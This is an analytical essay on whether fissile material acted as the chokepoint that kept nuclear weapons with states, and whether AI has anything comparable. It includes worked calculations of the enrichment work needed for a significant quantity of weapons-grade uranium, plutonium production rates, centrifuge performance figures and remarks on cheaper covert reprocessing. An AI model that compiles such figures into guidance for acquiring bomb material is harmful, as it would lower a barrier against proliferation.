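# Fissile Material as the Barrier That Kept Nuclear Weapons with States, and Whether AI Has One

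## The argument from the cost of a weapon to who holds power

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. No terrorist group, company or private person has ever built one. Some of the nine are smaller or poorer than the countries they want to deter, so the bomb has narrowed the gap in power between some weak states and stronger ones, but it has not done the same for anyone other than governments. The usual explanation is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are both very hard to make. If artificial intelligence (AI) has no comparable barrier, the power it confers could spread to private groups and individuals as well as states.

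Ten weeks after Hiroshima, the English writer George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the newspapers had printed diagrams of protons and neutrons but almost nothing on the question he thought mattered most: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" President Truman's remarks on keeping the secret from the Soviet Union suggested to him that the bomb was enormously expensive and that perhaps three or four countries had the industry to make one. While the bomb was still a rumour, he recalled, people had supposed that once physicists split the atom almost anybody could have the weapon, even a lone madman in a laboratory.

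Orwell thought that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Tanks, battleships and bombers favour the state, while muskets, longbows and hand grenades favour the people. The breech-loading rifle fell in between. It was fairly complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could easily carry it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could put up a fight for independence. The rule therefore depends on how easily people can get a weapon as well as how easily they can make one. Orwell admitted that it would have exceptions, and he added that a simple weapon gives "claws to the weak" only as long as nobody has an answer to it.

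Orwell expected the bomb to be as hard to build as a battleship, and to lead to two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another and safe from revolt at home. If it had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state, because the state would have lost much of its power over the individual. He did not choose between these outcomes. The strategist Herman Kahn, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later took up the possibility of barbarism.

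Orwell underestimated how many states would have the bomb. The American defence secretary Robert McNamara later overestimated it. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, he expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, and that many others could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits the nonproliferation regime, the treaties, inspections and export controls meant to stop the bomb from spreading, with holding the number at nine. This explanation differs from Orwell's, which considered only cost and difficulty.

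### Equalization between states, and equalization down

In the same month as Orwell's essay, the French admiral Raoul Castex published an article that seems to contradict it but addresses a different question. Orwell was asking who could get the bomb, while Castex was asking what it does for a state that has it. Castex wrote that a weak nation would own atomic bombs just as a strong one would, and that even if it had fewer, the number would matter little because each bomb is so powerful. Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024) traces the French idea of the *pouvoir égalisateur de l'atome*, the equalizing power of the atom, to that sentence. Orwell nearly agreed with Castex about the bomb's effect, since he too expected it to put its possessors on "a basis of military equality".

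Pierre Gallois, a French air force officer, made the idea famous in a 1960 book. *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* (Fried, 2026) places him among four generals whose writings shaped French strategy, and credits him with *dissuasion du faible au fort*, deterrence of the strong by the weak. In this reasoning, an attacker compares G, its gain from conquering the small state, with D, the damage the small state's bombs would do, multiplied by p, the chance that those bombs survive and arrive. The attacker is deterred if p × D is larger than G. Since one bomb can destroy a city, a few are enough to make D very large. The attacker's own arsenal matters only if it lowers p, either by destroying the small state's weapons on the ground or by frightening its leaders out of retaliating. Gallois argued that French bombers could destroy ten Russian cities even on the most pessimistic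 assumptions, and that France was not a prize worth that loss. President Charles de Gaulle's version was that deterrence is proportional to the stake.

The calculation needs someone calm to perform it. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer of the English edition thought the book a profound contribution but doubted that officials are saner, or make fewer mistakes, than intelligent people in other walks of life. French presidents have still kept the doctrine. According to *"Forward Deterrence" and the New Age of France's Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Emmanuel Macron spoke in front of a missile submarine on 2 March 2026 and said that no state, "however powerful, could shield itself" from the French arsenal. He added that one such submarine carries as much firepower as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War. In the same speech,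 Fried notes, he announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992, so the number of warheads evidently still matters.

Equalization here means that a weapon or technology narrows the gap in power between its weak and strong holders. Gallois wrote about equalization between states. Equalization down reaches below states, to small groups and individuals. In Orwell's account, the musket did some of this by making a popular uprising a serious military matter. He thought the atomic bomb would equalize the few states that owned it but widen the gap between governments and everyone else, because subject peoples would lose any power to revolt.

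### Fissile material as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that every route to a capability needs and that a few actors can withhold. In *National Insecurity*, the American lawyer Robert Chesney (1997) applied the word to nuclear terrorism. He listed seven things a terrorist would need (technical knowledge, funds, equipment, transport, willpower, credibility and fissile material) and asked whether a government could deny each one. He ruled out all of them except fissile material. The knowledge was in the open literature, and the equipment was sold commercially. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had put the cost at under a million dollars. An ordinary vehicle could probably carry the device. No government can reliably remove the will to commit such an act, and a terrorist could make his threat credible by handing over a sample of the material.

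Chesney's criterion was whether a government could substantially disrupt the supply of an input. Six tests identify what makes such disruption possible, and fissile material illustrates each.

- Every route needs it. A bomb-maker can choose uranium or plutonium, and there are several ways to produce either, but Chesney is categorical that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other.
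- It is costly to make. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), calls enrichment, the step that turns natural uranium into bomb material, difficult and expensive, and the main barrier to a uranium weapon.
- It has no substitute. Other radioactive material, spread by a conventional explosive, makes a "dirty bomb", which can contaminate a few blocks or even miles but produces no nuclear blast.
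- Nobody can copy it. If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, the owner has a kilogram less. Chesney feared a black market because it would let a buyer skip the hard work of production, but such a market only moves material that some state has already made. In 2024 the world held about 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium, by the Union of Concerned Scientists' figures.
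- Outsiders can detect it. Chesney thought the production technology extraordinarily hard to hide, though he conceded that Iraq had progressed far beyond what foreign observers expected. Explosions leave traces too. British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up debris from a covert Soviet test in Kazakhstan, an episode that the Modern War Institute, in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, recounts while doubting that AI will offer an equivalent of those filters.
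- It has few lawful uses. A typical power reactor runs on uranium far below bomb level, so an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium in an unexpected place has few innocent explanations to consider. There are some: the US Navy fuels reactors with it, and certain power reactors burn a fuel that contains plutonium. The plants are more ambiguous than the material, because an operator can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make uranium for bombs.

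An input can pass some of these tests and fail others, and the tests it fails show how control over it will fail. If people can copy the input, a single theft may permanently end control. If it has many lawful uses, people will obtain it through ordinary trade, and a government that tries to prevent this will also keep it from hospitals and banks.

### The two bomb materials

Physicists call a nucleus fissile if a slow neutron can split it. In discussions of weapons, fissile material means uranium or plutonium that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. In that reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, so the number of nuclei splitting grows at every step.

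Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, isotopes that differ only in their number of neutrons. A bomb needs uranium-235, and enrichment raises its share by separating the isotopes. Engineers measure the effort this takes in separative work units. Uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 percent or more, and typical power reactors use uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that any HEU could be used in a weapon, given enough material and expertise, and that some uranium below 20 percent could be too, in larger quantities.

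Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays mixed into the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, separating them is easier than separating two isotopes of the same element. But spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so the plant needs heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. A plutonium bomb also takes less material, roughly eight kilograms against twenty-five of uranium by Chesney's figures.

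### The three inputs to AI

Compute is the processing power, supplied by chips, that trains and runs AI models. In training, a model learns from data, which for the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Running the finished model for one user takes far fewer chips. Chips are physical objects that a state can count and stop at a border, so they are the obvious candidate for an AI counterpart to fissile material. But in *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) dispute the belief that national security risks grow in proportion to the compute used for the leading language models, which learn from text and produce it. They argue that American policy increasingly rests on this belief, and that the belief is wrong about how adversaries can acquire capabilities they could turn into weapons.

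Algorithms are the procedures by which a computer learns from data and produces answers. They include the model's design, the training method, and many techniques that make training cheaper. These are all ideas, which researchers publish, take to their next employer, or rediscover independently. Their nearest nuclear counterpart is the technical knowledge that Chesney removed from his list.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and run the weights, while developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the answers. Weights resemble enriched uranium in that most of the expense goes into producing them, but copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

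### The argument in steps

Most comparisons between AI and the bomb are part of an argument about institutions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an international body to govern AI and cited as a model the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, counter that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Other critics of the comparison add that AI has uses across the whole economy, and that it is digital and hard to detect.

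These last objections amount to the claim that AI fails two of the tests of a chokepoint, lawful use and detection. The critics raise them as reasons not to copy nuclear controls, but the same facts can also support an alarming conclusion about power. If AI has nothing like fissile material, whatever kept the bomb in the hands of states may not keep AI in their hands. That argument has five premises.

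1. Nuclear weapons equalize their holders. A weak state that has them can deter a strong one.
2. No one can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material.
3. Only states can make fissile material. The equalizing effect of the bomb therefore stops at states.
4. AI has no such input. Nothing that an AI system needs is both indispensable and beyond the reach of small groups and individuals.
5. AI gives its holder power of a comparable kind.

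Therefore AI equalizes down: it narrows the gap in power between states and the small groups and individuals beneath them.

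## Why bomb material is so hard to make

The argument's third premise is that only states can make fissile material. That premise depends on how hard and expensive it is to enrich uranium, or to make plutonium in a reactor and reprocess the fuel.

### Separating isotopes by mass

Chemists separate two elements by finding a reaction that one undergoes and the other does not. An atom's reactions depend on its electrons, and uranium-235 and uranium-238 both have ninety-two, so the two isotopes dissolve in the same acids and form the same compounds. Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, call their chemical properties "essentially identical". Their chemistry does differ very slightly, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) noted recent successes in Japan and France with enrichment methods based on conventional chemical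 engineering. But the enrichment industry developed around methods that use the isotopes' difference in mass.

That difference is small too. The main processes work on a gas, so a separate plant first converts uranium oxide from the mine into uranium hexafluoride, as the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains. Each molecule has one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms. Natural fluorine has only one isotope, so only the uranium makes some molecules heavier than others. The light ones weigh 349 atomic mass units and the heavy ones 352, a difference of less than one percent.

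In gaseous diffusion, compressors push the gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. At a given temperature, light molecules move faster than heavy ones by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of their masses. Here that factor is the square root of 352/349, or about 1.004, so the light molecules reach the holes and pass through slightly more often. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives 1.004 as the upper limit of the separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the gas that passes through, divided by the same ratio in the gas left behind. One pass can therefore raise the uranium-235 content of natural uranium from 0.711 percent to 0.714 percent at best. The plant has to compress the gas and repeat the step a great many times, which is why diffusion plants are enormous and use so much electricity.

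A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins very fast in a vacuum. The spin pushes heavy molecules outward harder than light ones, so the gas nearer the axis becomes richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation of gas up and down the tube carries the lighter isotope to one end and the heavier to the other, which increases the separation. The effect depends on the absolute difference between the two masses and grows steeply with the speed of the tube's wall. Wood and colleagues give typical separation factors of 1.2 to 1.5. Those factors imply that one pass through a centrifuge achieves as much as 45 to 100 passes through a diffusion barrier. Centrifuges also use far less electricity than diffusion, so a centrifuge plant can be small and hard to find.

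The principle of separating isotopes by centrifuge was public for decades before anyone built a reliable machine. Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston proposed it in 1919, and physicists in three countries tried and failed for more than a decade. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia succeeded in 1934, with chlorine, after he put the rotor in a vacuum to stop heat from stirring the gas. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, tried the centrifuge for uranium but gave up because nobody could make bearings that survived the speed. After the war, a group in the Soviet Union that included an Austrian prisoner, Gernot Zippe, developed a reliable design. Zippe repeated the work in Virginia after his release in 1956.

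Other methods rely on the difference in mass or on small differences in how the isotopes absorb light. Electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project used at its Y-12 plant, sorts charged uranium atoms with large magnets. Laser methods excite one isotope but not the other. The US Defense Department's *Nuclear Weapons Technology* (1998) judged laser methods promising but so difficult that even technically advanced states might not master them.

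### How much work a bomb's worth of uranium takes

Engineers need a measure of enrichment that does not depend on the machine. The physicist Paul Dirac supplied one in the 1940s. He assigned every mixture of two isotopes a value that depends only on x, the fraction that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

"Value" here measures how thoroughly the isotopes have been sorted, not how useful the material is. A half-and-half mixture has a value of zero, and the value rises as the mixture approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. Waste with almost no uranium-235 therefore has a high value.

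An enrichment plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns it into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, which the industry calls tails. The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

Separative work = P·V(x of product) + W·V(x of tails) − F·V(x of feed)

Separative work is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram is one separative work unit, or SWU. A diffusion plant and a centrifuge plant do the same number of SWU to make the same product from the same feed, but the diffusion plant uses far more electricity per SWU.

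Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium containing 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium containing 0.711 percent, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The total amount of uranium-235 doesn't change, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.25 kilograms of feed, of which 217.25 end up as tails. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is each value multiplied by its mass, with the feed subtracted from the sum of the product and tails, which gives 1.76 + 1,253.81 − 1,062.64, or about 193 SWU.

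The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material matters. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, the same amounts Chesney gave for a bomb. At 193 SWU per kilogram, producing 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 4,800 SWU and nearly five and a half tonnes of natural uranium. If the 25 kilograms counts only the uranium-235, the work rises to about 5,400 SWU, so roughly 5,000 SWU is a fair estimate for either reading.

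These numbers depend on the choice of 0.3 percent tails. An operator who lowers the tails to 0.2 percent needs only 176 kilograms of natural uranium per kilogram of product, but has to do 227 SWU. The choice depends on whether the operator is shorter of ore or of enrichment machines.

The same calculation for lower levels of enrichment shows which stages of enrichment take the most work. The fourth column divides the work by the amount of uranium-235 in the product, so the levels can be compared.

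| Enrichment | Natural uranium per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 percent | 10 kg | 6.2 | 138 | 65% |
| 20 percent | 48 kg | 38 | 192 | 89% |
| 60 percent | 145 kg | 125 | 209 | 97% |
| 90 percent | 218 kg | 193 | 214 | 100% |

Fuel for an ordinary power reactor, at 4.5 percent, has already had almost two-thirds of the work done on it. Uranium at 20 percent, the line at which it legally becomes highly enriched, has had almost nine-tenths. This seems odd until one counts atoms. In natural uranium there are about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4.5 percent there are 21, and at 20 percent there are 4. Enrichment consists of getting rid of uranium-238, and most of it goes at the start. (The percentages assume that the plant feeds back whatever uranium-235 the later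 steps leave behind. If it throws that away, the later steps cost somewhat more.)

So the percentages in news reports can mislead. Going from 60 to 90 percent enrichment covers a third of the range but takes only about a fortieth of the work. A bomb also doesn't strictly need 90 percent. Bunn and Wier note that the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb averaged 80 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a state with its own enrichment plant could easily more than double its output of weapons-grade uranium by starting with low-enriched instead of natural uranium, which fits the table. Civilian plants are also large by military standards. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

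Commercial enrichers charged around $100 per SWU in the early 2020s, so the separative work in a significant quantity comes to about half a million dollars. The price is low because a plant spreads its construction cost over years of output. But the plant's customers are ordering reactor fuel, and a group seeking bomb material could not simply buy the same service. To do the work itself, the group would need its own plant.

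### Making plutonium and getting it out

Making plutonium avoids the isotope problem, but it takes so many neutrons that only a nuclear reactor can practically supply them. *Nuclear Weapons Technology* gives the rule of thumb that a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated on that basis that a 30-megawatt reactor, running 90 percent of the time, would make about ten kilograms a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. Such a reactor is small next to a commercial power station, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, but someone still has to fabricate its fuel, cool its core and put up a building to house it. It also needs either enriched fuel or a large amount of very pure graphite or heavy water, which slow the neutrons down so that natural uranium will sustain the reaction.

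When the Manhattan Project began, the world's supply of plutonium was far less than a millionth of a gram, and scientists could only guess at its chemistry. The project's engineers went from a reactor producing 250 watts to one producing 250 megawatts, a millionfold increase. Anyone starting now can skip the basic research but still has to build and run a reactor.

To reprocess used fuel, operators dissolve it in hot acid and separate the plutonium from the leftover uranium and the fission products, which are the fragments of the atoms that split. Radiation from the fission products makes heavy shielding necessary, and Bunn and Wier point out that it also prevents anyone from going in to fix a leaking pipe or a stuck valve. Difficult repairs led operators to close some commercial plants soon after they opened, such as West Valley in the United States and a facility at Windscale in Britain,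 even though both countries already had nuclear weapons.

This shielding protects the workers, and *Nuclear Weapons Technology* reports that some observers have suggested a builder could relax the safety measures if he regarded his technicians as "expendable". This would make the chemistry cheaper, but the group would still need a reactor. The technicians, who would have the rarest skills in the group, would also have to live long enough to finish. The plant would still vent radioactive gases and leave highly radioactive waste to dispose of.

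### What the first plants cost

The Manhattan Project is the best-documented case of a country paying for all of this at once. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) lists its spending by site through the end of 1945. The figures below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, with the smaller Oak Ridge items combined.

| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
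|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% |
| Oak Ridge: Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25% |
| Oak Ridge: everything else | 199 | 11% |
| Hanford: plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Los Alamos: bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
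| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took four percent of the money. K-25 alone cost almost seven times as much.

Wellerstein says about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went on producing bomb material, while Bunn and Wier cite a US Department of Defense figure of more than 90 percent. Both figures are defensible, because Oak Ridge and Hanford together account for 84 percent of the budget, and adding raw materials and heavy water brings the total to just over 90. Bunn and Wier also quote the department's broader claim that "90 percent of the overall difficulty" of making a nuclear weapon lies in producing the material. Difficulty has no unit, so this can only be an expert judgement, and the Manhattan Project's budget is probably the closest thing to a measurement that supports it.

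The total was large even for a country fighting a world war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with $31.5 billion for all the bombs, mines and grenades the United States bought during the war. The $20 billion produced four atomic devices, one of which was not used. According to Wellerstein's *Doomsday on the Cheap* (2013), the fissile material in the Hiroshima bomb cost well over $1 billion at the time, while gold weighing as much as the whole bomb would have cost five or six million dollars.

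Dividing the total by four bombs exaggerates the cost of each, though. Nearly three-quarters of the money went to building plants, which kept producing after the war. The project's leaders were also in a hurry and unsure what would work, so they built three kinds of enrichment plant as well as the plutonium reactors, and heavy water plants in case graphite failed. A later country could choose just one route. So the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the minimum cost of a bomb, but better evidence of how the cost divides between the material and everything else.

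Much of the Manhattan Project was industrial work. About 130,000 people took part, roughly one American in a thousand, and far more of them ran the plants at Oak Ridge than worked at Los Alamos. The physicist Niels Bohr reportedly told a colleague he had always said that making a bomb would take turning the whole country into a factory, and that the Americans had done just that. Wellerstein explains that Germany was nowhere near a bomb because, although its physicists were not very far behind, it never got from laboratory understanding to industrial production. He also explains why newspapers were full of the physics that annoyed Orwell. The government's official history concentrated on physics because physicists everywhere already knew most of it, and left out the harder chemistry, metallurgy and plant construction.

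### What a smaller programme costs, and who could pay

Later programmes were much cheaper. South Africa built six simple devices for less than $1 billion in 1980s money, using its own technology and no more than 400 people, according to *Nuclear Weapons Technology*. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) estimated that the cheapest route to material for one bomb a year would cost about $200 million if the work were done openly and without international controls. It gave a small reactor and a primitive reprocessing plant as an example of a straightforward approach. A larger, secret programme could cost $2 billion to $10 billion and might still fail or be discovered. Iraq spent many billions before 1991 on several enrichment methods at once.

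Chesney cites an estimate from the same office of under $1 million for building a device, excluding the cost of making its material. The two estimates cover different tasks and neither is precise, but even on the cheapest assumptions about production, the estimate for making the material is two hundred times higher.

The $200 million figure is of little use to an armed group because it assumes a builder who can work in the open. A group would have to hide a reactor or an enrichment plant from every government, including the one whose territory it was on, for the years it took to build and run. That would raise its costs towards those of Iraq's secret programme, although it would presumably want fewer bombs. Bunn and Wier name al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as the most capable and best-financed groups to have sought nuclear weapons. The little that outsiders had learned about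 either group's efforts did not suggest that it had put together the means to make a bomb. Bunn and Wier consider it "virtually inconceivable" that a terrorist group could produce its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Eighteen years later, the National Academies' *The Risks Associated with Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2024) also concluded that building and operating the necessary plants is beyond non-state actors.

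Money is only part of the reason. Many companies and some individuals could afford two hundred million dollars, and Wellerstein thinks a few multinational corporations could probably build a bomb if governments let them use the technology freely, but no government does. The Office of Technology Assessment lists other requirements, such as the ability to manage a complex project over many years, with a large scientific workforce, and to keep it secret. Governments are unusually well placed to do this because they control the territory, can legally detain people who talk, and do not have to hide from their own police. The premise that only states can make fissile material therefore accurately describes who has made it and who is likely to, though it would be more exact to say that it takes a state or someone a state allows to try.

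### Finished material carries the work with it

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment called the plants that make weapons material the principal "chokepoints" for controlling the spread of nuclear weapons. Four years later, Chesney applied the word to the material itself. The difference matters because even an intact, well-guarded plant can stop being a barrier if some of its output gets out. The office thought that buying finished material on a black market could be many times cheaper than making it.

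Some sceptics about nuclear terrorism overlook the difference between making bomb material and building a bomb from it. Bunn and Wier quote Kamp, who argued in 1998 that countries with vast resources, such as Iraq, had failed to build a bomb, so a small group would hardly find it easier. They reply that Iraq spent its billions trying to produce the material, so its failure is little evidence of what a group could do with material that somebody else had made. They add that a state wants weapons that are safe, reliable and light enough for a missile, while a terrorist might settle for one crude device in a truck.

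The reply is convincing but easy to overstate. If production accounts for 90 percent of the difficulty, the remaining 10 percent is still hard. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that even the simpler designs posed significant technical challenges, and that a builder who fell short on any one of them would get no significant nuclear explosion, rather than a smaller one. The National Academies say only that a crude device "may be within the reach" of a group that already had highly enriched uranium.

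The physics of the two materials also determines whether a government can restore the barrier. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that an operator can dilute enriched uranium with natural uranium to make ordinary reactor fuel, and that a thief who stole this fuel would need an enrichment plant to recover bomb material. On the figures above, he would still have about a third of the enrichment work to do, which is enough to stop him. An operator can also mix plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel, but because the two are different elements, a fairly simple chemical process can separate them again. Unlike spent fuel, this mixture contains no fission products to make the separation dangerous.

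## Whether cost alone kept the bomb with states

Money looks like the main obstacle in the Manhattan Project's accounts, but those date from the 1940s, and costs can fall as industry improves. Several scholars also doubt that cost explains enough, and point to practical skill, competent management or a safe place to work. If they are right, only states may still be able to make fissile material, but the barrier could rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with cost.

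### What three physicists could design

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began a secret test of how far a country could get toward a bomb using only public information. Livermore called it the Nth Country Experiment. American analysts had spent years asking which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, and after France tested one in 1960, they began to worry about an "Nth country." The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the experiment.

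The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would make a difference to a small nation's foreign relations. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use any unclassified literature and computing help, but no secret material. They communicated only in writing with the committee that supervised them, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

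Livermore expected the work to last a year. It took nearly three, although the physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years in all. They could have finished a simple uranium design much sooner, but they chose a harder plutonium one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results than interesting problems.

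By the end of 1966 they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a truck. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who compiled the laboratory's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

An appendix to the report estimated that plutonium would be the Nth country's major expense. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The design took three person-years, while making the plutonium would have taken several hundred person-years for every year of production. The lack of a design was probably not what kept small countries from having the bomb in the 1960s.

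The experiment is weaker evidence of what an ordinary group could do. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had Livermore's library, and nobody tried to build the device. The Energy Department still withholds most of the report, including the list of books and articles the physicists used. The Archive usually argues for disclosure, but it finds it hard to fault the view that design information deserves special protection.

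### Skills that nobody can look up

Drawings may leave out much of what a builder needs to know. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. They define its opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. For example, a cook following an explicit recipe also relies on a mostly tacit sense of when the dough is right.

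They conclude from this that if all the weapons designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", even with every document intact, and that building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them. According to The Independent's account of the argument, newcomers would fail at first and then learn slowly, and even an experienced laboratory scientist sometimes needs a teacher in the room or a long period of trial and error.

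Frank had made much the same point when he introduced the results of the Nth Country Experiment to officials. After the war, people had believed that a spy could carry the secret of the bomb to another country on a few pieces of paper. Frank thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. His view is compatible with the experiment's result, which showed that good physicists could work out a design on paper from public sources but left open how much trouble they would have had building it.

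The history of the centrifuge is better evidence on this point, because people did build the machines. Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme in 1987. Wood and colleagues report that it floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped, after which Iraq built and tested a modified version of an old design from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Pakistan started with A.Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for Urenco in the Netherlands and had copies of its blueprints and contacts in the industry.

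A small team can build centrifuges if it starts from an existing design. In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to find out how hard centrifuges were to make, starting from the Soviet design that Gernot Zippe had reproduced in Virginia. According to a history by the engineer R. Scott Kemp, cited by the National Security Archive (2012), a team of no more than fifteen people took fifteen months to learn to make every component themselves and to get a cascade running, which is a set of linked centrifuges that pass the gas from one to the next.

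The commission also tried to keep the knowledge from spreading. In 1960 its staff proposed that the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands classify their centrifuge research, but they recognised that this would protect only the latest improvements. German work was then unclassified, and Brazil had already bought some machines. Iraq's early trouble suggests that a shortage of experienced people can also delay a programme, though the German engineers may have brought designs as well as skill. But a country can shorten such a delay by hiring experienced people.

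### Why many state programmes failed

Money and territory have not been enough for many governments either. Hymans reports in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects that states launched after 1970 definitively failed, and that even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. These failures and delays occurred even though nuclear hardware and knowledge were spreading throughout the period.

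Hymans, a political scientist, blames the trouble on how rulers treat their scientists. In The Diplomat (2012), he says that most projects up to the 1960s belonged to states with professional bureaucracies, which encouraged scientists and engineers to work to a high standard. Most attempts since about 1970 have come from "neo-patrimonial" states, where a ruler governs through personal loyalty. He argues that such rulers interfere, and their experts stop behaving like professionals. Hymans accepts that export controls and inspections have had some effect in recent years, but considers them less important.

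Yugoslavia is one of his cases. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) recounts that Josip Broz Tito started a nuclear energy programme in the 1940s, which was poorly organised and lost scientists to the West. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Tito ordered his generals to produce one too, but they never did. In China, Mao Zedong gave a gifted manager, Nie Rongzhen, the freedom to run the work, and Nie took only about five years to reach a test. Mao's China is not an obvious example of a professional bureaucracy, so the comparison is better evidence that good managers and restrained rulers matter than that the type of state does.

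Scholars in a roundtable published by ISSF agreed that the book was exemplary, though they disagreed with parts of it. Its emphasis on organisation also fits Dennis's list, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, of what a country needs to acquire nuclear weapons. Along with the material, the plants and the money, the list includes physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

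Hymans studied governments, so applying his argument to anyone else takes some guesswork. A small private organisation might be better run than Tito's Yugoslavia. But an armed group that demands personal loyalty and punishes dissent would have the same problem as a neo-patrimonial ruler, and would find it harder to recruit good engineers.

### The case that cheap centrifuges removed the barrier

The most serious challenge to the argument from cost comes from Kemp, a former US State Department adviser on nonproliferation. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) claims that nearly every state can build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or any materials that export controls could block.

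*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of a small centrifuge plant with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

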